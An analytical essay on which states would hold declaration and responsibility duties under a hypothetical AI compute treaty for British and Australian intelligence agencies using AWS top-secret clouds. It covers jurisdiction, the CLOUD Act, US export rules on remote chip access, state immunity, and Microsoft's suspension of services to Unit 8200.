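# Treaty duties for allied intelligence computing on American companies' top-secret clouds

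## What are the British and Australian top-secret clouds?

In 2021, according to press reports, Britain's intelligence agencies hired Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, to hold top-secret data and help them run artificial intelligence (AI) on it. Australia's government announced a similar deal in 2024. AWS is American, which complicates any agreement to limit or report AI computing, because treaties bind states and here a company from one country provides the computing for another country's government. Three states could be asked about the same servers: the host state, where the data centre stands; the user state, whose agencies run the work; and the provider's home state, where the cloud company is headquartered and registered. No AI treaty in force obliges any of them to answer.

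The duty to declare and the duty to answer for a breach are separate and can fall on different states. A declaration is a formal report by a State Party (a state bound by the treaty) of the facilities, equipment or activities that the treaty covers. Verification is checking whether declarations are true and complete. Both are routine and don't depend on anyone being accused of a breach, and the drafters of a treaty can assign the duty to declare to whichever state they think best placed. The duty to answer arises only after someone has broken a rule, when the other parties want to know which state must put the matter right. Lawyers then need to establish attribution, the legal step that treats the conduct of a person or body as the conduct of a state.

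Suppose a treaty required states to report every data centre with more than a certain number of AI chips, and also banned training runs above a certain size. Australia would be an obvious candidate to report a data centre in Australia. It is much less obvious that Australia should answer for a banned training run that the American company's employees carried out there on their own initiative. The two duties overlap in one way, because leaving a data centre out of a declaration is itself a breach, so a rule about who must declare also determines who can commit that breach.

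Both duties also depend on jurisdiction and control, which people often confuse. Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over a place, a person or a company. Control is actual power over a place or activity, with or without legal authority. A government has both over its own computers in its own building. With a cloud, a state may have jurisdiction over a company but lack control of its server hall in another country, which the state's officials cannot enter.

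A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing in its data centres. The industry calls the largest providers, including AWS, hyperscalers. Their ordinary customers share a public cloud, while a top-secret cloud is a separate service that a provider builds for a government's most highly classified data. The American version came first. AWS describes it as dedicated infrastructure for the US intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense, also open to "mission partners" in civilian agencies, research centres and private industry. Because the agencies, servers and company are all American, that service doesn't raise the difficulty described above, which begins when allies buy the same kind of service.

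### The British contract

Nearly all the specific public information about the British contract comes from one Financial Times story, published in October 2021. The Irish Times' *Amazon strikes deal with UK spy agencies to host top-secret material* carries the same text. Four people familiar with the discussions told the Financial Times that Britain's spy agencies had signed the contract that year. Those involved had not meant the details to become public. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which intercepts communications, had championed the purchase. MI5, the domestic security service, and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, would also use the cloud, as would other departments such as the Ministry of Defence during joint operations.

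Industry experts estimated that the agreement was worth £500 million to £1 billion over ten years, or £50 million to £100 million a year if the agencies spread the spending evenly. For comparison, the first contract of this sort, which the CIA signed with AWS in 2013 on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies, was worth $600 million.

People with knowledge of the deal also said that all the agencies' data would stay in Britain and that Amazon would have no access to the information on the platform. These statements matter more for a treaty than the price does. Keeping the data in Britain would make it the host state, and without access Amazon could not itself describe the work on its servers in any detail. Neither statement has an official source. GCHQ told the Financial Times that it would not discuss its business relationships with technology suppliers, and AWS declined to comment.

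Outside experts found the claim about location believable but could not confirm it. In *UK Intelligence Agencies and the Commercial Cloud*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Ardi Janjeva and James Sullivan judged it "most likely" that the agencies store and process the data in Britain. They also thought the network was probably air-gapped, meaning physically isolated from unsecured networks. The trade news site Data Center Dynamics placed the data in Amazon data centres in Britain, and added that the company might still learn something from how the agencies used the service. It did not know whether an American law on data that US companies hold abroad would apply. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, instead supposed that Amazon had agreed to build a British facility that only the spy services could enter, according to SiliconANGLE's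 *AWS wins contract to provide cloud storage to UK spy agencies* (2021).

The two pictures differ over who controls the facility. In an ordinary Amazon data centre, the company's staff work on site, replace broken machines and know roughly how many there are. In Woodward's version, British officials control access, and Amazon is more like a builder who has handed over a house. The site would be on British territory either way, but a treaty that put duties on whoever controls a facility could apply differently in the two cases. Woodward was guessing, and there is no public evidence for choosing between them.

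The British government has come close to acknowledging the arrangement but has not confirmed it. When the story broke, a spokesperson for the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not mention the contract. The spokesperson said that Britain had used private-sector technology in national security for decades and that classified information gets the same protection whoever supplies the technology.

Ministers have been more open about the military's own cloud, which is one classification level lower. Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2025) records a written parliamentary answer from October 2025 in which the defence minister Luke Pollard confirmed that Google would provide "Secret Cloud" services to the Ministry of Defence for at least five years. The British government is therefore willing to name an American supplier of classified computing in public. Its silence about AWS probably has more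 to do with who the customer is, which would be a problem for any treaty that relies on intelligence agencies to volunteer facts about their computing.

The Financial Times reported that the cloud would power AI speech recognition that can pick out particular voices from hours of intercepted recordings and translate them. It would also let the three agencies search each other's databases faster and officers in the field overseas share data more easily. Ciaran Martin, who had run GCHQ's cyber security branch until the previous year, said searches of very large data sets that used to take the agencies weeks or months would take minutes, but denied that the agencies would collect more data.

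In February 2021, months before the AWS contract became public, GCHQ said it was using AI to find patterns in vast amounts of global data, in order to counter hostile disinformation and catch child abusers (Tidman, 2021, *Amazon strikes deal with UK spy agencies to host classified material*). It had used simpler tools such as machine translation for years. This official account is good evidence of GCHQ's ambitions but weak evidence of what runs on AWS machines.

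An AI workload is a computing job that trains an AI model or runs a trained one. The British uses that people have named mostly involve running trained models. The agencies might well tune a speech model on their own recordings, which would count as training, but on a small scale compared with building a large general-purpose model. A treaty that capped only very large training runs would probably not apply to the work in the Financial Times story. A treaty that required states to report big computing sites would cover the building if the site was big enough, regardless of what the agencies did in it.

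GCHQ first wanted a British provider, but domestic companies lacked the scale and capabilities, according to two people familiar with the deal. Janjeva and Sullivan thought that building a British alternative would likely have cost far more than the Amazon contract and brought more risk. Martin accepted that restricting a vendor's access to data becomes "extremely important" when the vendor is foreign, but thought the agencies could manage the risk if the company came from a reliable country. Gus Hosein of the campaign group Privacy International objected to a partnership "agreed in secret", and said that Parliament, regulators and the public needed to know much more. Parliament could examine the subject through its Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies and, RUSI noted, had just listed cloud technologies among its current inquiries.

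### The Australian contract

The Australian deal is better documented because the government announced it. On 4 July 2024 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, published *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence*. They committed at least A$2 billion over the next decade to a partnership between AWS and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's counterpart to GCHQ. AWS would "establish a sovereign TS [top secret] Cloud in Australia" for the Defence department and the intelligence agencies.

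The users have been officially identified too. The Office of National Intelligence's *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud* (2024) put the number of intelligence agencies at ten and named that office, which coordinates them, as the programme's sponsor. ASD is AWS's partner and, in practice, its lead customer. ASD is clearly part of the Australian state, since it is a statutory agency that reports to the defence minister.

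Much of the physical detail comes from the press. In *Amazon wins contract to store 'top secret' Australian military intelligence*, Greene (2024) reported for the ABC, the public broadcaster, that the cloud would occupy three highly secure data centres at secret locations around the country. A local AWS subsidiary would run it, operations would start by 2027, and operating costs would add billions to the initial A$2 billion. The last point is slightly at odds with Marles's statement that the A$2 billion would "establish and operate" the platform, although he said "at least" A$2 billion, which allows for a higher total.

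Data Center Dynamics also reported that the Australian project would have three facilities and a 2027 target, and that the system would stay under Australian law and be "fully sovereign". The technology site iTnews reported in *Australian government signs AWS to deliver $2bn top-secret cloud* that AWS would both build and run the cloud. Albanese and Marles had promised Australian businesses work on the design and construction, but iTnews could not establish what those businesses would do.

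These descriptions rely heavily on the word "sovereign", which the government's announcement does not define. It could mean that the servers are in Australia, that Australian law governs them, that Australians operate them, or that Australia owns them. The first is official. Press reports that a local subsidiary is the operator support the second and something like the third. Nobody has publicly claimed the fourth. The subsidiary is presumably an Australian company in law, but its parent is American, whether or not the cloud is called sovereign.

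Before AWS, Microsoft negotiated with the Office of National Intelligence for about 18 months and pulled out in 2022, according to *The long and winding road to Amazon's $2 billion 'top secret cloud'*, an article in the Australian business publication Capital Brief. AWS began talks with ASD later that year, according to the same article, or in early 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics. The customer therefore changed from an office that coordinates other agencies to one that runs its own operations, including offensive cyber operations, and will use the cloud heavily.

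The official statements on AI contain little detail. Albanese and Marles wrote only that the cloud "provides opportunities to harness" AI and machine learning. On the day of the announcement, ASD's head, Rachel Noble, said her agency would make more use of AI to analyse data, according to *Australia spy agency moves intelligence data to cloud in Amazon deal*, a Reuters story published by BusinessWorld. Capital Brief described an environment, sealed off from the internet, in which the agencies could "build and deploy" AI. If "build" is accurate, the Australian sites might host some training, though one word in a business publication is weak evidence for that. No one has reported training on the British cloud.

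Australian officials were unusually open about sharing with allies. Marles told reporters that the project would give Australia "a common computing operating environment" with American forces. Noble spoke of a space that would transform how Australia's agencies work together "as agencies and partners", and Capital Brief suggested that allies might be less reluctant to share intelligence with a country that had its own top-secret data centres. This does not mean that American agencies will run jobs on the Australian servers, because compatible systems can exchange files without either side computing on the other's machines. If American personnel did run AI workloads there, the servers would have a second user state and would no longer serve only Australian agencies.

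By late 2026 officials were saying little publicly about the project. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Corporate Plan 2026-27*, which covers the years to mid-2030, does not mention the Top Secret Cloud or AWS. The closest it comes is a commitment to deliver "enabling technical capability" to the intelligence agencies and the armed forces. The plan confirms that ASD will keep prioritising funding for REDSPICE, the roughly A$10 billion cyber and intelligence programme that Noble said the cloud was a vital part of. ASD's performance measures also include assessing and authorising Top Secret networks, so the agency that ordered the cloud may well also approve its security, though it has not said so.

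Commentary on the wider programme, REDSPICE, is no more precise. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, judged in 2026 that REDSPICE had moved "from promise to delivery", but acknowledged that this assessment relied largely on ASD's own reporting, with little evidence that outsiders could check. The 2027 target therefore rests on a 2024 press report, which ASD has neither repeated nor withdrawn in its current plan. That silence is not evidence of delay, because ASD routinely reports part of its performance through classified channels.

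### What neither government has published

The largest gap in the public information is the number of AI chips in each cloud. A treaty on computing would probably need to count them, and because chips differ greatly in speed, the count needs a common unit. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing speed of one H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. No public figure exists for either cloud in H100-equivalents or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of how much computing a training run uses.

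The contract values are little help in estimating how much AI computing the clouds contain. The Australian contract's A$2 billion was about US$1.3 billion in 2024. If we assume, for round numbers, that an H100 with its share of a server costs US$30,000, spending 1% of the money on such chips would buy about 430 of them, 10% would buy about 4,300, and half would buy more than 21,000. A cluster of 430 would be modest and suited to running speech and search tools, while 21,000 chips would make a serious site for training models. The public facts are consistent with any of these amounts. The same is true of the British contract, which has a similar estimated value and whose AI uses are only a little better known.

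The second gap is that outsiders could not say who owns the hardware in these two clouds. In an ordinary cloud contract, the provider owns the machines and the customer pays for time on them. The agencies could have followed that pattern, or they could have bought the machines outright and hired AWS to install and maintain them. Capital Brief wrote that ASD would pay AWS at least A$2 billion, which fits both arrangements. Ownership matters because a treaty might well put a duty to report on the owner of the equipment.

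The Australian sites have no public addresses, and even the number of British sites is not public. Nobody has published the text of either contract, so the public does not know which company signed with GCHQ, what the Australian subsidiary's legal position is, how many AWS employees work inside, or what either government could order them to do. A state required to declare such a site to other states would have to tell them things it has so far kept from its own citizens.

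### The states and the operators

The table lists who plays each role in each arrangement and how strong the evidence is. The operator is the body that runs the data centres day to day.

| | British cloud | Australian cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | United Kingdom (reported, from unnamed sources) | Australia (official) |
| User state | United Kingdom: GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, with the Ministry of Defence and others in joint operations (reported) | Australia: the Defence department and ten intelligence agencies (official) |
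| Provider's home state | United States | United States |
| Operator | Unknown. AWS supplies the service (reported), but who staffs the site is not public | A local subsidiary of AWS (reported by Greene) |

Each cloud involves a host state, a user state and the company's home state, but the host and the user are the same country. This makes both contracts easier to deal with than the general problem. If Britain had to report both the computing on its soil and the computing of its agencies, the two duties would cover the same servers, and Britain could meet them with one declaration. The United States' only certain link to either site is the company's nationality, and the hard question in both cases is whether that link should create any duty.

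Users can also be in a different country from the servers. The Financial Times reported that British officers would reach the cloud from field locations overseas. When an officer abroad starts a search, it runs on servers in Britain, and only the laptop is in the country where the officer is working.

Neither country relies on AWS alone. Besides the British ministry's Google contract, Australia's Defence department has a multi-year agreement for air-gapped Google services, according to iTnews' *Defence to consume air-gapped Google Cloud services*. That agreement supports the Defence Secret Environment, which is also one level below top secret. A treaty covering only AWS and the intelligence agencies would miss a good part of the classified computing that the two governments buy from American firms.

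### Japan and NATO

Other American allies are moving the same way. *Japan Eyes Use of Cloud Services to Manage Defense Secrets* (2026), a Jiji Press story of 1 August available from Adnkronos, cites unnamed sources who said Japan's Defense Ministry was considering commercial cloud services for highly classified information, including defence secrets. The ministry has until now handled such data on its own systems. It planned to request preparatory funds in its fiscal 2027 budget. A commentary published later that month by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described the providers as American and the shift itself as starting in fiscal 2027, whereas Jiji reported only a plan to request preparatory funds for that year. The commentary also raised the question of how Japan would keep sovereignty over its secrets. Janes, the defence publisher, lists the expansion of a "Defense Cloud"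 in the same budget request, but this may not be the project Jiji's sources meant.

NATO has officially cleared a commercial cloud, but for much less sensitive material. Stanciuc (2026) reported in September, in *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*, that AWS was the first cloud provider approved to handle NATO Restricted information in all the alliance's member states. NATO Restricted is the alliance's lowest classification, as Gizmodo noted when Apple's phones and tablets got a similar clearance. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre, part of the Spanish intelligence service, assessed AWS against NATO's technical directive for public clouds, and NATO then approved the findings and made them available to every ally.

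The approval covers only AWS's side, so each government must still use its own national process to accredit the systems it builds on top. NATO also wants to go further. HQ SACT (2026), the headquarters of its command for modernising the alliance's forces, has asked companies to bid to supply a fully isolated off-premises cloud and a commercial cloud isolated by encryption.

AWS says that its approved services can now support NATO Restricted systems in any of its 15 cloud regions (clusters of data centres) in NATO countries. If national rules allowed it, a Dutch ministry could run such a system on the company's servers in Aragón, Spain. Spain would then be the host, the Netherlands the user and the United States the provider's home state.

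## Which states have legal power over the same servers?

In the Aragón example, Spain, the Netherlands and the United States would each have some legal authority over the same machines. At each British or Australian site, only the host government and the United States have a claim to such authority.

Both claims rest on well-established grounds. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct on its territory, or conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study of who operates data centres outside the United States, takes both principles from the *Restatement (Fourth)*, a standard summary of this law by American jurists. Australia can therefore regulate a server hall on its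 territory, while Congress can regulate what AWS does in that hall because AWS is an American company. The state using the servers also has a claim over its own agencies, but here that adds nothing to the power Britain and Australia already have as hosts.

In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may apply its laws to much that happens abroad, but may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2010) that American investigations inside another country need at least the host's acquiescence, and preferably its help. The FBI therefore cannot send agents into a British server hall without at least Britain's acquiescence. However, an American court can order Amazon to produce something or stop doing something, and punish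 the company in the United States if it refuses.

American courts can also compel foreign companies to hand over records held abroad if those companies have American business to lose. In the early 1980s, courts ordered the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with a Miami branch, to hand over records from the Caribbean despite local secrecy laws. When the bank was slow to comply, a court fined it about $1.8 million.

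In 2025, Britain could not make an American company that had its own government's support apply British surveillance law to Americans. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers serve a company with a secret "technical capability notice", which obliges it to stay able to supply data. Ministers reportedly served one on Apple, though Deedman and Propp (2025) note in *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement* that the government will neither confirm nor deny this. According to Defense One (2025), the notice would have affected Apple users worldwide, including Americans. Apple went to a British tribunal, members of Congress from both parties objected, and in August the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had dropped the demand. That autumn, with the law unchanged, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new notice covering only British users.

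### American orders to American companies

The United States obtains data stored abroad mainly through the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018. How far an American criminal statute applies abroad depends mostly on what Congress intended, according to a 2023 Congressional Research Service report. In 2013 prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016 because Congress had not clearly extended the relevant statute abroad. Congress extended it with the CLOUD Act before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

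A provider must now produce customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Peter Swire and two co-authors (2020) point out in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* that this test replaces location as the deciding factor. Keeping the British agencies' data in Britain therefore does not by itself protect it. The other reported term of the deal, that Amazon has no access to the information, would protect it much better, because an order to Amazon yields no readable data if GCHQ alone holds the encryption keys.

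An American order to Amazon could obtain some of the facts that a computing treaty would ask for without touching the agencies' secrets. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI regulators should work through cloud companies, partly because those companies already have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. It says these records are probably enough to recognise the training of a very large model and to measure how much computing a workload used. Finer details, such as what data went into the training, would require access to the customer's code and data. The paper covers commercial clouds, and on an isolated government site the usage data might never leave the building. Amazon must still know what equipment it delivered and what it invoiced.

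The US government could not use the CLOUD Act to collect figures for an annual declaration, because the act serves criminal investigations and prosecutors need a suspected crime. The act also may not apply to a top-secret cloud. The underlying statute defines a "remote computing service" as storage or processing offered to the public, and a cloud built for one government's intelligence agencies probably doesn't fit that definition.

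Washington would need a dedicated regulation to collect declarations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI moved towards one by directing the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule.

Nobody has publicly reported an American attempt to use the CLOUD Act against an ally's classified cloud. AWS has said that, since it began counting in 2020, it has not given the American government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. The count is the company's own and would not cover customer records.

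### The agreements with Britain and Australia

The CLOUD Act also lets the American government sign data agreements with other countries. American law otherwise forbids providers in the United States from giving the content of communications to a foreign government. A British detective who wanted a suspect's emails had to go through the Justice Department and often wait months. Under such an agreement, British authorities can send the order straight to the company.

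Britain signed its CLOUD Act agreement with the United States in October 2019, and it took effect in 2022. Australia signed its own in December 2021, also for the purpose of "countering serious crime", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement Between the Governments of the U.S. and Australia*. The Australian agreement took effect on 30 January 2024, according to the Australian Government's *Data Access Agreement* (2024). Deedman and Propp report that Britain had made 20,104 requests under its agreement by October 2024. The United States has made far fewer.

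The part of the British agreement that matters for the top-secret cloud is its limits on whom each side may target. Under the text in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom*, American orders may not intentionally target any British governmental entity or anyone located in Britain, or target someone else to learn about them. An American prosecutor therefore cannot use the agreement to obtain GCHQ's data.

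The protection has a large gap because Article 11 preserves all of both governments' other legal powers. A prosecutor who relied on American law without invoking the agreement would not have to follow its restrictions. The agreement also covers companies only to the extent that they serve the public, or process data for companies that do, so it probably does not cover the top-secret cloud.

The agreements also do not add to the US government's authority over companies. Covington's *U.S. and U.K. Sign CLOUD Act Agreement* (2019) explained that neither the Act nor the British agreement establishes jurisdiction over a provider where none already exists. Any power to compel a provider comes from domestic law.

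The agreements may help the two allies more through a provision of the CLOUD Act. A provider that receives an American order for the contents of a foreign customer's communications can ask the court to cancel or narrow it if obeying would risk breaking the law of a country with such an agreement. The judge then weighs the American interest in the evidence against the foreign government's interest in preventing disclosure. Handing over a spy agency's data would almost certainly break British secrecy law, so Amazon would have a strong case. The protection lasts only while the agreement is in force, and Britain's five-year term ends in 2027 unless the two governments extend it.

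British ministers have said little about these risks. In March 2026 the technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament that his department had made no central assessment of what the CLOUD Act means for government data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Service Providers* (2026). GCHQ may have made its own assessment, but it would be unlikely to publish it.

### Export rules that follow the chips

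American export law covers chips of American origin, and many that foreign factories make with American technology, even outside the United States and regardless of who runs the data centre. Reselling the chips abroad or putting them to a new use can require a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge.

Until November 2026, US export controls largely did not cover remote use of computing hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that the controls did not apply to selling computing capacity over a network, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore rent time on one in a third country.

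BIS narrowed that opening with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule aims to prevent circumvention through data centres in third countries.

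The threshold is low, at 12 million units of "total processing performance" according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which would cost about US$23 million at the assumed price of US$30,000 each, or less than 2% of the Australian contract's initial value.

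The rule also covers changes after the original sale. Suppose a data centre in Norway buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. The new use can require a licence, even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original purchase. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites, because BIS adds up data centres that share resources over a network.

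None of this restricts GCHQ or ASD today, since neither sells computing to Chinese companies. The country-by-country licence requirement does not cover advanced chips for Britain and Australia either. In the same rule, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. But BIS can change the list of countries quickly. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States, and it took effect before the public could comment. Washington could write a similar rule to make reporting a condition of supplying chips for allied clouds.

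Such a rule would be hard to avoid, because there are few substitutes for American-designed processors. Richardson and colleagues found them in every AI project abroad for which they had chip information. An allied government would still be subject to these rules if it bought the machines outright from AWS.

### Does a local subsidiary change this?

A local AWS subsidiary will run the Australian cloud, according to the ABC. This makes almost no difference for export purposes, because the licence conditions apply to the chips no matter who holds them. BIS also considers a buyer's parent company when it identifies the buyer. Under guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May, a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China counts as Chinese for these licences.

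Under the CLOUD Act, American legal power over the servers depends on what the parent company can obtain. American courts have long applied the Act's phrase "possession, custody, or control" in ordinary lawsuits, but they disagree about its meaning. Some ask whether the parent has a legal right to the subsidiary's documents, and others ask whether it could get them in practice. A parent that owns all the shares and appoints the directors will often meet both tests. Secrecy laws and an air gap might keep the contents of the Australian cloud out of the parent's hands, but the subsidiary's accounts and equipment orders would probably reach the parent in Seattle, as they do in any multinational.

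Governments that want more distance from American law can restrict ownership. France's SecNumCloud certification for sensitive data limits how much of a provider non-European shareholders may own, so Microsoft supplies technology to Bleu, which the French firms Orange and Capgemini own. Nothing public suggests that Australia asked for anything similar. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (Ruohonen, Stark and colleagues, 2026) describes a European Commission scale that reserves its top score for clouds under complete EU control, with no critical dependencies outside the EU. By an Australian version of that standard, a cloud that AWS builds and runs would fall short even if all its staff were Australian.

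The United States has sometimes tried to command subsidiaries directly. In June 1982 the Reagan administration, hoping to delay a Soviet gas pipeline, forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for it. Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets ministers forbid companies in Britain to obey certain foreign orders, to direct several firms to ignore the ban. Washington lifted the ban in November. Having a local subsidiary gave the host government a company it could issue its own orders to.

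### What Britain and Australia can do

Because the servers are on their soil, Britain and Australia can use force, while the United States can only apply pressure. British police can search a building with a warrant, and Parliament can pass a law to take over a data centre. The National Security Act 2023 also makes it an offence to enter or inspect certain defence and intelligence sites without authority, so an American official would need British permission to count the servers at one of them.

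Britain and Australia also have legal power over the staff who run the servers. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to government contractors as well as officials, and Australia's Intelligence Services Act 2001 makes it a crime for contractors of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) to pass on its information without authority. An AWS engineer in Canberra who copied ASD's files to satisfy an American court could go to prison in Australia. Both governments can also withdraw a person's security clearance, which in practice ends their work on the site.

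The company is harder to command because much of it is elsewhere. Ministers in both countries can compel technology companies to give their agencies technical help. During a serious cyber attack, Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 also lets the government direct the operators of important data centres and, as a last resort, have ASD step in. Australia also has its own blocking law, which lets the attorney-general forbid people to produce documents in Australia for a foreign court. None of these powers would make engineers in Seattle write software updates. Australia could put pressure on AWS through its large commercial business in the country, where the company announced A$20 billion of data centre investment over five years in 2025. Doing so would damage a supplier on which Australia's own agencies, banks and hospitals rely.

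### State immunity

Under state immunity, one country's courts do not ordinarily judge another country's sovereign acts or seize its official property. The United States, Britain and Australia each have a statute on it. The American statute, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, specifically protects a foreign state's military property from seizure to satisfy a court judgment. An American court would have little chance of making GCHQ itself hand over intelligence files.

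Britain's immunity is less clear if the order goes to Amazon rather than to Britain itself. In 2014 the Supreme Court let a creditor of Argentina demand information from banks about the country's assets, since nothing in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 shielded a state from such requests. The court left judges free to consider privilege and respect for foreign governments. In 2023, in a case about the Turkish state bank Halkbank, it held that the Act does not cover criminal prosecutions, which leaves immunity there to older judge-made law. Most CLOUD Act orders arise in criminal investigations. Britain could argue that an order for its intelligence data is in effect an order against Britain, and a judge might well agree, but no court has settled the point.

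International courts have not settled whether a state's documents are inviolable wherever they are. In December 2013 Australian security officers seized papers and electronic data from the Canberra office of a lawyer for Timor-Leste, which sued on the ground that they are. In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Australia to keep the material sealed while the case went on. Australia returned it the following year, and the case ended without a ruling on Timor-Leste's main argument.

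Immunity would not exempt these clouds from a treaty, because states can consent to declarations and inspections. Without an ally's consent, it would be unclear whether the United States had the legal authority to keep a promise to report that ally's intelligence computing. The United States could order Amazon to disclose what Amazon knows, but it would have no clear right to information Amazon does not have.

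### How much foreign computing American companies run

Britain and Australia are not unusual in depending on an American operator. Richardson and colleagues used public sources to list 775 planned and existing data centre projects, worth US$360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States. They recorded the nationality of each project's operator, meaning the company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it.

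| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country (not Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The American share is much larger by value than by number because American companies run the expensive sites. If a country had nine data centres worth $100 million each under local operators and one American campus worth $900 million, the American share would be 10% of projects but 50% of value. Weighting by value is sensible because few projects publish their chip counts and a large site usually has more computing than a small one. But value is only a rough guide to computing, since land and labour cost more in some countries, bulk buyers get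 discounts, and, as the Australian contract shows, a budget can reveal almost nothing about how many AI chips it covers.

The biggest weakness is that 36% of the value has no identified operator. American companies' share is 48% if they run none of it and 84% if they run all of it. Among projects with a known operator, their share is about 75%. The sample may also lean towards projects with well-known partners, because the researchers began by asking an AI search tool about each country's "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies, though they checked the entries by hand. They warn that Chinese projects are probably underreported.

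Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, so the figures leave out two years of rapid building. They are good evidence that American operation was common then, but much weaker evidence of its exact share today.

Richardson and colleagues also estimated how much of the world's computing the United States could claim authority over. They started with a figure of 54% for capacity inside the United States and added 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%, or about 80% for AI data centres. The calculation mixes measured capacity with investment value, and it counts possible legal claims whether or not Washington could enforce them. It would count an ordinary Amazon data centre in Frankfurt the same way as an air-gapped site for Australian intelligence agencies.

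### When Microsoft cut off Unit 8200

A cloud operator can restrict a customer's services without an order from any government. In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to GCHQ, was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud in the Netherlands and Ireland. Microsoft brought in outside lawyers for a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands.

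Here the host, the user and the provider's home state were three different countries, and none of them is known to have ordered the cut-off. Microsoft enforced its own terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. It relied on internal documents, messages and financial records, without reading the customer's files. This supports Heim and colleagues' view that providers can keep useful records and restrict access when a customer breaks the rules. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had published the story, and said it had not known what the unit was storing. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before the cut-off. Ending the service gave Microsoft no control over data the customer had already moved.

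AWS would probably find it harder to do the same to GCHQ or ASD. Unit 8200 reportedly had a separate area within Azure, but Microsoft manages that commercial cloud over its own network and could disable a subscription from its offices. A remote command could not reach an air-gapped cloud, so someone would have to shut it down from inside, and the people there are likely to hold clearances from the host government and answer to its secrecy laws. AWS could still withhold software updates, spare parts, new chips and expert help. Those measures would degrade a system over months, giving the agencies time to look for another supplier.

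A customer can also negotiate protection in advance. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus, bars the companies from suspending service even if Israel breaks their terms of use. It reportedly also requires them to alert Israel through coded payments when they give its data to a foreign court and cannot say so openly. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations. If the report is right, Amazon has agreed with one foreign government to limit its power to suspend service, the power that Microsoft used.

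## Whose conduct is it when an agency breaks a rule on a foreign company's cloud?

When Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, it was enforcing its own terms of service, so nobody had to decide which state had done wrong. That question would have to be answered if a treaty were broken. Suppose Britain, Australia and the United States had joined a treaty forbidding any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and such a run took place on a top-secret cloud. Existing law would determine which state was responsible for the run, unless the treaty had its own rules on the point.

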